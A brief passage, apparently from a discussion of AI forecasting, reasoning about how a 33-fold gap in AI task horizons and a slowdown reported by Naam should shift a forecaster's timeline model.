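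A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, that would move the trend model's dates about 20 months later and leave its shape unchanged. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, moving the dates won't be enough, and the forecaster should shift weight to the slower model. Four months of data is too little to show whether the gap will keep widening, so the forecaster could decide now how many more months of slow growth would justify the shift.
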